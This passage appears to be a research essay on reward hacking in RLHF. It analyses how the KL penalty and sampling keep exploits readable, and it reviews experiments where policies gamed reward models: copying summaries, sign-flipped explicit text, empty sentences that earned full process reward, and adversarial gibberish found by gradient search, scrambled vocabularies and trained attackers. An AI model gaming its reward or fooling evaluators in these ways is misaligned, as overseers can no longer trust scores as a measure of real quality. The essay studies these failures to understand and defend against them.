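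The coverage coefficient above compares the probabilities of whole responses. The token-level version compares the probabilities of one token at a time, given the tokens before it. The difference is like that between a combination lock that gives no sign until all 133 dials are right and one whose dials each click when they reach the right position. Finding the Starling string by random sampling takes about 10^582 samples if only the complete string gives a signal, but could take as few as 3 million (133 tokens at about 24,000 tries each) if each correct token gives one.

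Foster and colleagues prove that exploring token by token can replace sequence-level coverage with token-level coverage, under an extra assumption about how the best policy can be represented. Ordinary RLHF gives no feedback after each token, because the reward model scores only the finished response. If a policy wrote the first ten tokens of an adversarial string and continued in plain English, the reward model would score that mixture and give no credit for the policy having written part of a higher-scoring string.

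A string can also become more probable without appearing in any sample, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for changes of this sort. Let s(y) measure some trait of a response, let T be its average over the policy's output, and let ω(y) be the response's new probability divided by its old one. Since the average of ω is 1, one update changes T by

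ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is the trait's base rate times the average of ω − 1 among responses that have it. If 5% of responses flatter the user and an update makes them 1.2 times as probable on average, the share of flattering responses rises to 6%.

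Reinforcement learning can directly reward a trait only if some sampled response has it. A softmax policy gives every string some probability, but the probability of the Starling string would have to double about 1,900 times before the string appeared once in a million samples. Until then, its probability could rise only as a by-product of rewards for other text.

Soubki and colleagues observed by-products of this kind in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, regardless of the suggestion. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The covariance formula closely accounted for the changes they measured.

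The formula makes it possible to measure whether a trail leads towards gibberish. Among the responses the policy currently writes, the stranger ones must score higher for updates to favor them. If they score lower, as random strings do, training moves the policy away from gibberish. Whether stranger responses score higher or lower could differ between reward models and could change during a run.

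### Staying near the start without a penalty

So far the difficulty has been that samples miss rare responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, show that a policy can get stuck even if it averages over every possible response. They prove that for any one prompt

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the number of tokens in a response and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If the responses that the policy is likely to write all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, however much better some rare response would score.

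An adversarial string barely changes the standard deviation of the scores. If every other response to a prompt had the same score and the Starling string scored 2.57 points higher, the standard deviation would be about 3 × 10^−291.

Razin and colleagues tested the consequences on seven text-generation datasets with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had poor rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate or adding randomness didn't solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on example answers helped. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for all of them. Examples can introduce responses that the policy would hardly ever have sampled, but nobody includes adversarial strings among them.

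With a reward model, fluent responses usually differ in score, and almost all of the gradient comes from those differences. Later, when every response contains the same successful exploit, the theorem suggests that training could stall and leave a higher-scoring string undiscovered. GRPO is a partial exception because it divides by the spread of the scores, which enlarges small differences. Those differences might reflect quirks of the reward model, but they would still be differences between responses that the policy had written.

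In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested more directly whether policies stay near where they start. They used GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, to train a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Performance on unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged as the models learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task but damaged older abilities much more.

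The damage grew with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, and reinforcement learning produced less divergence. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differ in whether the model learns from its own samples and whether training makes bad answers less likely. Training the model on its own samples kept the divergence low, even with a simple method that only reinforced the successful ones.

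A small image classifier illustrates the mechanism. Its task is to identify whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. It answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image, so many policies are perfect. Reinforcement learning settled on one near the original model, while supervised training learned whichever policy its arbitrary labels specified. When the researchers calculated the closest perfect policy and used it to make the labels, supervised training did less damage than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from its tendency to reach solutions close to the original model.

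This supports the exploration argument, since the models stayed close to their starting point even with β at zero. But the experiments involved choices between equally good solutions, whereas an adversarial string scores higher than the fluent alternatives. A preference for the nearest of several equal solutions doesn't show whether training would eventually reach such a string. The rewards also had a maximum that a model could reach in normal language. A reward model rarely has such a clear maximum, and a policy can keep finding small gains and moving further from its starting point.

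### Exploits that work on many prompts

Developers train one policy on thousands of prompts at once, which should favor exploits that work on many of them. Suppose a run draws two million samples, spread evenly over 10,000 prompts, so that each prompt gets 200. An exploit that works on only one prompt has to turn up in that prompt's 200 samples, so the policy needs to produce it there around 1 time in 200 or more often. An exploit that works on every prompt can turn up in any of the two million samples. Once the policy has learned it on some prompts, it will probably use it on similar ones too.

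Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They point out that discussion of these pressures currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, which measurements could test. Such measurements could test the argument that varied training favors general exploits.

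The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the effect of varied training. In each environment (a type of task and its reward), the policy can either think about how its work will be graded or rely on a skill specific to the task. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. If thinking about the grader gives better results at first and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, the policy comes to favor it once there are enough environments. The rarer such thinking is at the start, the more environments this takes. The post presents this as a hypothesis and reports no tests on language models, but notes that the same reasoning could apply to other patterns that increase reward in enough of the training.

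Flattery can raise the score on almost any prompt a person might write. Gradient attacks usually fit a string to one prompt. If the string scores highly only on that prompt, training on varied prompts makes it even harder to learn. This is an inference, because the toy model doesn't cover reward-model exploits.

The breadth of the training data helps explain why policies don't memorize a separate string for each prompt, but it explains much less about why they don't learn unreadable text that works on every prompt. A meaningless ending that raised every score would work as widely as flattery, and the main obstacle would again be that the policy never writes it. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary, their policy learned to produce high-scoring nonsense for prompt after prompt.

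One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could lead a model to try more effective strategies. That would change what the policy samples, and so weaken any argument based on the original model's probabilities. But while such reasoning is a good way to find what graders generally reward, such as confidence, thoroughness and agreement, it is a poor way to guess which of 10^102 strings a particular network overrates.

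## Experiments that remove, reverse or vary the KL penalty

In theory, exploits could be readable either because of the KL penalty or because training uses samples from a model that already writes well. The direct way to separate these explanations is to remove the penalty and leave the rest of training unchanged.

### GPT-2 without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues ran one of these experiments in 2019 with GPT-2. The policy received an excerpt from a novel and wrote the next 24 tokens. For this experiment they replaced human judges with a small classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive.

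With the penalty on, the policy wrote cheerful but normal sentences, such as "He was a real hero to the people in town." With the penalty off, it continued all three published prompts with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of a positive review.

This output is word salad, neither a fluent exploit nor an adversarial string. Most of it is common English words, and "instantly" and "easily" would fit in an enthusiastic product review. But some of it looks arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason for "These" to raise a sentiment score.

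The optimal-policy formula predicts this collapse to one string for every prompt when β is zero. The KL penalty also keeps output varied, so the unpenalised run might have failed only because its output lacked variety. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a second unpenalised run that had a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. They aimed for 30 nats over 24 tokens, which is like choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each position. The outputs varied, but they were recombinations of "Love this ride", "instantly", "Liam" and the fragment "prisingly", with the same average score. The penalty therefore kept the other runs readable by pulling their output towards ordinary text.

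The result also limits the argument from exploration. GPT-2 would practically never have produced this string at the start, yet training reached it within an ordinary run. This is probably because a sentiment classifier's score rises with each added cheerful word, even after the sentence has stopped making sense, so the policy can increase its reward in small steps. A reward model trained on human comparisons of whole answers may not reward these small steps as much. The samples without a penalty all come from the review classifier, so they are weak evidence about reward models of that kind.

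The runs that used human preferences had divergence targets of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. The text stayed readable, and labelers preferred the trained policy's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

The KL penalty didn't prevent exploitation when Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on two summarization tasks with a fixed penalty coefficient β of 0.03 or 0.1. The policies learned to copy, taking 98% of their summary sentences directly from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the labelers' shortcut, and the policies exploited it in fluent English.

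### A bug that reversed the reward

During the same project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the lowest-rated text. Ziegler and colleagues had told their labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even if the text was happy. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

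They remark that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, and that this run stayed coherent because the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. This sounds backwards, since a reversed penalty ought to push a policy away from normal language. The account makes sense if there were two reversals, one inside the other:

1. The correct training signal is r − β log(π/π_ref). The policy gains from a higher score and loses by moving away from the reference policy.
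2. Reversing the whole signal gives −r + β log(π/π_ref). The policy now gains from a lower score and also gains by moving away from the reference policy, so its text should fall apart.
3. If the penalty inside the signal has the wrong sign as well, the result is −(r + β log(π/π_ref)), which equals −r − β log(π/π_ref). The two reversals cancel for the penalty but not for the score.

The four possible combinations are:

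| Score | Moving away from the reference policy | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Penalised | Readable, high-scoring (the intended set-up) |
| Rewarded | Rewarded | Incoherent, high-scoring |
| Penalised | Rewarded | Incoherent, low-scoring |
| Penalised | Penalised | Readable, low-scoring (the accident) |

The accident fits the idea that the penalty determines whether text is readable and the reward determines its subject. Explicit scenes are also common enough in fiction that a model fine-tuned on novels could write them without moving far from its starting point.

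But this was one unplanned run, and nobody repeated it with only one of the signs reversed, so the claim that the text would otherwise have been incoherent rests on the researchers' general experience. The reversed reward also had an unusually easy target, because the labelers' instructions singled out one kind of readable text as very bad. The policy might have found that kind of text first even without a penalty. A controlled test would run all four combinations of reward sign and penalty sign from the same starting model and compare the text after equal numbers of steps.

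### Quality at a given distance

A KL penalty can keep text readable without making it better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the penalty's effect on quality. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores, treating the gold score as true quality.

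The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the gain in gold score over the initial policy with R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The gain grows almost in proportion to d at first, then more slowly as the logarithm increases. It peaks where the slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the peak value of d and therefore about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at 20 nats, all of the improvement is gone by about 148 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality reached a higher peak at a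 larger divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, so it affected quality much as ending training early would.

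The penalty could preserve fluency even if a graph of gold score against KL divergence shows no benefit from it. Suppose a penalised run settles at 20 nats, while an unpenalised run has the same gold score at 20 nats but continues to 300. The final penalised model could write normal prose while the final unpenalised model writes word salad.

The gold score doesn't measure readability either, because the gold model is itself a reward model and may overrate some kinds of gibberish. Gao and colleagues published no text from the reinforcement learning runs, so we can't tell from their curves what the policies were writing when quality fell.

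"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" includes text from best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from that policy, and even n = 60,000 gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. The gold score could still fall as n grew. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single riddle are noisy (the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55), but the example shows that overoptimization can produce readable text.

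Gao and colleagues warned that their result on the penalty might depend on the training settings, and later work suggests that it does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on everyday instructions, with and without a penalty, and stopped each run early according to its win rate. The penalised policy did better at all three model sizes, whereas the two should have done about equally well if the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. With 3 billion parameters, the penalised policy beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time, compared with 44.2% without the penalty and 26.3% before reinforcement learning.

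Experiments also showed that staying close to the original model isn't valuable in itself. One variant periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy, which let the model move further from where it started. On a Reddit summarization task, this raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Another variant dropped the KL penalty and instead penalised large policy gradients, to steer training away from narrow peaks in the reward. It had the highest win rate on the everyday instructions, at 59.2% for the largest model. Methods other than an explicit tie to the reference policy can therefore also limit exploitation.

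### How far the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy. More data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

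The formula follows from the fact that the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A policy that diverges by K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the rest. The lower of these two limits determines the gain. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more nats.

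To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. The data support very slow growth in the peak score more firmly than the exact formula, although the square root had a clearer advantage with larger proxies.

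The work adds a rule for how the limit should change with data, but it doesn't revise Gao and colleagues' findings about reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues sampled all their test responses from one fixed model. They then either picked the best of up to 8,192 samples, which reaches a divergence of about 8 nats, or reweighted the samples using the optimal-policy formula. They name policy training as a next step.

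The rule also can't serve as a target in nats for reinforcement learning. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a one-billion-parameter policy against a proxy built from 116,000 comparisons. The logarithm of 116,000 is 11.7, but the gold score peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, presumably because much of the policy's movement is unrelated to the reward.

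The theory assumes that responses nobody has compared are of average quality, so choosing one brings no gain or loss. This assumption is the most useful part of the theory for the question of readability. Nobody has compared gibberish responses either, but they are much worse than average, so a policy that produces them would lose far more than the theory suggests.

### Runs with a weak penalty or none

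*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the training objective does not refer to the original model when β is zero. If the trained model still resembles the original, the resemblance must come from where training starts, how large the updates are and when the developers stop.

A weak KL penalty often fails to protect quality. Ono and colleagues tried several values of the penalty coefficient β in their summarization runs. At 0.001, the gold score collapsed. At 0.01, it rose and then fell, and the final policy won only 21% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 16% before training. However, we can't tell from a falling gold score whether the text became unreadable or merely worse.

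*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward meant to reduce false statements, which checked each response as a whole against retrieved documents. With the KL coefficient β at 0.001, the policy learned to exploit this reward with readable text, writing brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors because they said almost nothing. Short answers are easy to sample from any chat model and can earn full reward, so the policy had no further reward to gain from stranger outputs.

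Ackermann and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of how the penalty and the reward interact. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. In one, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model read the solution and the correct answer and gave a mark from 1 to 5. Both kinds of run ended with the same test of accuracy:

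| Reward and penalty | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Program, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Language model judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |

Removing the penalty did no harm when the program gave the reward, and it helped the smaller model, but it ruined the larger model when the judge gave the reward. The judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy fell, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that the policy trained without the penalty began to add too many brackets and invent HTML tags. Rewards for mathematics usually require some brackets or tags around the answer, so the policy was probably already writing a few, which training could then reinforce.

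In all these cases, the policy still wrote recognisable text without an effective penalty: cheerful words, brackets and tags, or very short answers. None of it resembles the mixtures of code and foreign words that a search for high scores can find. This suggests that the penalty protects grammar and formatting, but that sampling from a fluent model does more than the penalty does to keep training away from adversarial strings. The scrambled-vocabulary attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues is consistent with this. It also had no penalty, but it found adversarial strings once the scramble had removed the fluent starting point.

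The large training runs that drop the penalty are less informative, because most of them also drop the reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty for moving is unnecessary. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so a normal, correct solution already earns the maximum. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers removed the penalty for tasks with such rewards, while Kimi K2 kept it for stability. These developers released working models, which rules out wholesale gibberish in the answers. But the reasoning before the answer is sometimes unreadable, and this kind of reward doesn't penalize that.

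PPO and many of its relatives also restrain the policy through clipping. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, the algorithm stops rewarding further change in that direction until it has drawn new samples. Gao and colleagues noted that this slows the policy's movement away from the initial model. It even seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. But clipping limits only the size of each step, so a token whose probability rose by 20% in each of 100 successive batches would end up about 80 million times as likely as before, if it started out rare enough.

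Clipping can't explain why Ackermann and colleagues' unpenalised policies stayed mostly recognisable, because the team made only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip. In the experiments with everyday instructions, the learning rate, a limit of 500 or 1,000 updates and early stopping restricted how far the policy moved. The policy won 44% of its comparisons, which is unlikely for one that wrote gibberish, so its text was probably still readable when training stopped. The experiments don't show what the same policy would have written after a hundred times as many updates.

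## Gradient search and reinforcement learning compared on the same kind of evaluator

The KL penalty experiments changed the settings of reinforcement learning but kept it as the search method. Researchers can also compare different search methods on the same evaluator. If gradient attacks and reinforcement learning find the same errors in a reward model, the form of an exploit depends mainly on the reward model. If they find different errors, it also depends on the search method.

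### Two searches on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both gradient search and reinforcement learning on process reward models, which score every step of a worked solution instead of giving one score to the finished response. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained to locate the first mistake, so for that model they used the lowest score of any step. Both rewards run from 0 to 1.

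The gradient search looked for a single string of tokens that would raise the average reward when added to each of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Unlike the swap-by-swap search described earlier, it starts with a blend of every token in the vocabulary at each position in the string and follows the gradient towards blends that earn a higher reward. A growing penalty on blending gradually takes effect until each position is reduced to a single token.

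With 100 added tokens, the average reward on Skywork-1.5B rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same string raised the average from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 contest. The tokens were mostly formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". This is closer to word salad than to an adversarial string, although the search could have used any token in the vocabulary.

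For the reinforcement learning runs, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the 2024 problems. The only reward came from the process reward model. They ran this on Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B:

| | Skywork-1.5B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest score of any step |
| Token search: reward with nothing added | 0.237 | 0.658 |
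| Token search: reward with 100 tokens added | 0.954 | 0.437 |
| Reinforcement learning: reward reached | above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: correct answers | 4% at most | 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate, flawed solutions | One empty opening sentence |

On Skywork-1.5B, the two searches seem to have exploited related errors. The policy learned to write solutions that sounded like careful mathematics, while the token search found the connecting words used in such solutions, with no mathematics between them. Reinforcement learning started from a model that writes in sentences, which could explain why only its exploit was grammatical. Tiwari and colleagues don't report whether the trained policy used more of the same connecting words, so the overlap is suggestive at best.

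They tested how much of the trained policy's reward came from its style by having GPT-4o reword its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scoring them again. The original model averaged 0.246 on these problems, the trained policy 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained in training, or 43%. The drop is unlikely to be a side effect of rewording itself, because rewording ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average.

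The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to content. But the policy solved at most 4% of the problems it trained on, so correct solutions can make up only a little of this content. Some of it may have been reasoning that the reward model scored highly but that didn't lead to a correct solution.

### Why the token search failed on Qwen

Adding 100 optimized tokens lowered the reward from Qwen-7B, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this reward model resists the attack entirely. They suggest that using the lowest step score as the reward protects it, because tokens that raise one step's score lower another's. Yet a policy trained with reinforcement learning got a perfect reward from the same model within 100 updates by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score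 is high.

The token search couldn't have found this exploit, because it could only insert tokens between the question and a flawed solution. The flawed steps stayed in place, and the worst one still determined the reward. A search that could delete the solution might have done as well as the policy. The token search's failure is therefore weak evidence about both the Qwen model's robustness and gradient attacks in general.

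The search also seems not to have found the best strings it was allowed to use. On Qwen-7B, inserting a single token lowered the reward from 0.658 to 0.355, so a search that could leave the text alone would have done better. On Skywork-7B, the best 50-token string it found scored 0.352 and the best 100-token string scored 0.346, though extra tokens ought to help or at least do little harm. The averages also come from very few solutions. With nothing added, Qwen-7B gave an average reward of 0.658 to the eight training solutions and 0.287 to the eight held out.

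Restricting the search to real tokens made it much harder to raise the reward. Tiwari and colleagues also let the search add an arbitrary list of numbers in place of a token's internal representation, and one such list raised Skywork-1.5B's reward substantially. One real token raised the reward only from 0.237 to 0.289.

Tiwari and colleagues list the settings of the token search in detail but give no KL coefficient for GRPO, which some developers use with a KL penalty and others without, so it is unclear what part the penalty played in the reinforcement learning runs. It probably made little difference for the empty sentence, because chat models often open a solution with a sentence of this kind and the policy only had to learn to stop there. If the original model stopped there once in 10,000 responses, always doing so would add 9.2 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.01, the penalty would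 be 0.09 points, much less than the exploit could gain.

The way developers combine the step scores also affects what training finds. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that training against a process reward model collapsed at the start when the reward was the sum of the step scores. When the reward was the lowest step score, training matched methods that use checkable answers and took only 30% as many training steps. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, by contrast, exploited the lowest-score rule almost at once. Checkable rewards may explain the difference, because the best model in *Stop Summation* also received them for a tenth of its training, and an empty opening sentence would not earn them.

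### Reinforcement learning on a scrambled vocabulary

The comparison on process reward models leaves open whether reinforcement learning can find adversarial strings without a reward model's gradients. The scrambled-vocabulary attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* shows that it can. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, using ordinary GRPO with no KL penalty. At first the policy wrote normal answers, which the scrambling turned into nonsense before they reached the reward model.

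They tested it with 100 prompts and eight responses to each, on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark:

| Text given to the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.15 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.78 |

The search started about 15 points below random tokens and finished 26 points above GPT-5. The policy had no information about why a response scored well, so the lack of gradients can't be the main reason ordinary training rarely finds adversarial strings.

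Training could make progress because every response in a batch was nonsense, so garbled responses competed only with each other. The one that scored best became more probable, even if its score was terrible by normal standards, and the updated policy generated the next batch. In ordinary training, the policy would rarely sample any of these strings (the coverage problem), and a garbled response would usually lose to fluent ones.

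High-scoring nonsense wasn't especially rare before training, either. Nine of the 800 scrambled responses (1.125%) outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, though none of the random strings did. These may have been prompts on which GPT-5 scored poorly. Still, if about one scrambled response in 90 beats a good answer, a policy has plenty of examples to learn from.

The result held with a second scramble and a second reward model. For the second scramble, Zhang and colleagues used a policy from a different family, Qwen3-8B, and looked up its token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary. The same number stands for different tokens in the two vocabularies, so this also turns prose into nonsense. The trained policy averaged 33.64, and 97.6% of its responses scored higher than GPT-5's. On a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, the trained policies from both versions also outscored GPT-5, though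 by smaller margins. They averaged 14.81 and 16.86, while GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12.

The high scores depended on nearly the whole string. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the second version to different lengths and scored the pieces. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and those of 1,792 tokens averaged about 7. At the full 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in training, the average jumped above 30. A method that built the string one token at a time and checked the score as it went would have produced little sign of success until near the end. Reinforcement learning scored only complete responses, so low scores for unfinished ones didn't hinder it.

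The experiment lacks a control run that uses the same training with no penalty and no scramble. Without it, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the nonsensical start and how much from removing the penalty. A policy trained that way might end up writing flattery, or it might become unreadable too, as the GPT-2 policy did on the sentiment classifier.

The scramble also makes the policy start from nonsense and, at the same time, removes the fluent exploits that would otherwise compete. Flattery is useless if the reward model receives it as scraps of code. The policy could in principle have learned to write text that scrambling would turn into readable prose, but it would have been extremely unlikely to produce such a sequence of tokens.

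The trained policy probably didn't stay fluent in its own vocabulary. The scrambled responses keep repeating a few strings, and a one-to-one scramble preserves repetition, so the policy's own text must have been repetitive too. Without a penalty, and with no reward for fluency, a policy can evidently move far from normal writing. This counts against the idea that a pretrained model's habits are strong enough to always keep its text readable. Those habits seem to last in ordinary training partly because the reward model gives fluent answers decent scores.

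### An attacker that writes to the reward model directly

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also trained a language model to attack reward models, but without a scramble. Their attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model reads exactly what it writes. The main change is to the reward. A second reward model scores each response as well, and the attacker earns

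r₁(y) − λ r₂(y)

provided that r₁, the score from the target, is above the average for ordinary answers. Otherwise it earns much less. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so once a response has passed the threshold, the attacker gains far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. Neither part of the published formula includes a KL penalty.

This attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to responses with no punctuation. Those responses are poor but readable, whereas Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as limited to natural language, which isn't quite right for the attack on this third model.

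So a policy can reach gibberish from a fluent start without a scramble, but the attacker's reward pushed it in that direction. Gibberish lowers the second reward model's score, and the attacker earned eight to twelve points for every point that score fell. Ordinary training has no such bonus. The gibberish was also part of a long, otherwise normal response, and the policy needed only an above-average score from the target, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policy wrote entirely nonsensical responses and got extreme scores.

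For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies on the same reward models for three times as many steps as gave the best results. They counted an attack as successful if the target reward model preferred the response to an alternative and the judge preferred the alternative. With human judges, the results were:

| Target reward model | Ordinary training, run too long | Trained attacker |
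|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

In a separate test, they trained the target on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which also served as the judge. Ordinary training succeeded on 8% of the test prompts, while the attacker succeeded on all of them. Policies trained for too long often still wrote good answers with small flaws, such as too much formatting.

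The ordinary training runs by Bukharin and colleagues are the closest available substitute for the control that Zhang and colleagues left out. The policy started fluent, the reward model received its actual words, and training continued well past the best point without producing gibberish. The match is inexact because Bukharin and colleagues describe their ordinary training as including a KL penalty, and the longest runs lasted only 240 steps.

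Language models were less reliable than people at recognising the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, a reward model vulnerable to gibberish. Human judges rated 83% of those attacks as successful, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language model judges. A falling score from such a judge may therefore be an unreliable sign that text has become partly unreadable.

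The attacks also helped repair reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the preference data as rejected responses and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. Ordinary training on the repaired reward model could run for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, but peak quality was only slightly higher. So the odd errors that a dedicated attacker finds may be related to the ones that eventually spoil ordinary training, even though ordinary training rarely reaches them in the same form.

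### Choosing each token by reward

A search can also use a reward model while a language model is writing, without training either of them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use this method, which they call REFORM, to find responses that a reward model scores wrongly. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a language model trained to prefer bad answers. At each position, the search takes the k tokens that this model considers most likely and picks the one with the highest value of

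r(text so far plus the token) + α log π(token | text so far)

The second term is there because choosing by reward alone can make the text incoherent, even though every candidate is among the model's most likely next tokens. Each token can be plausible in its place while the whole response is one that the model would almost never write. For example, if the search always picked a token with a probability of 1%, a response of 100 tokens would have a log-probability of −460.

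The likelihood term acts much like the KL penalty. The complete response that maximizes r(y) + α log π(y) is also the most probable response under the optimal-policy formula, with α in place of β. Picking one token at a time only approximates this, because the reward model has to score unfinished text. This token-by-token search would probably miss strings like those of Zhang and colleagues, which scored badly until nearly complete.

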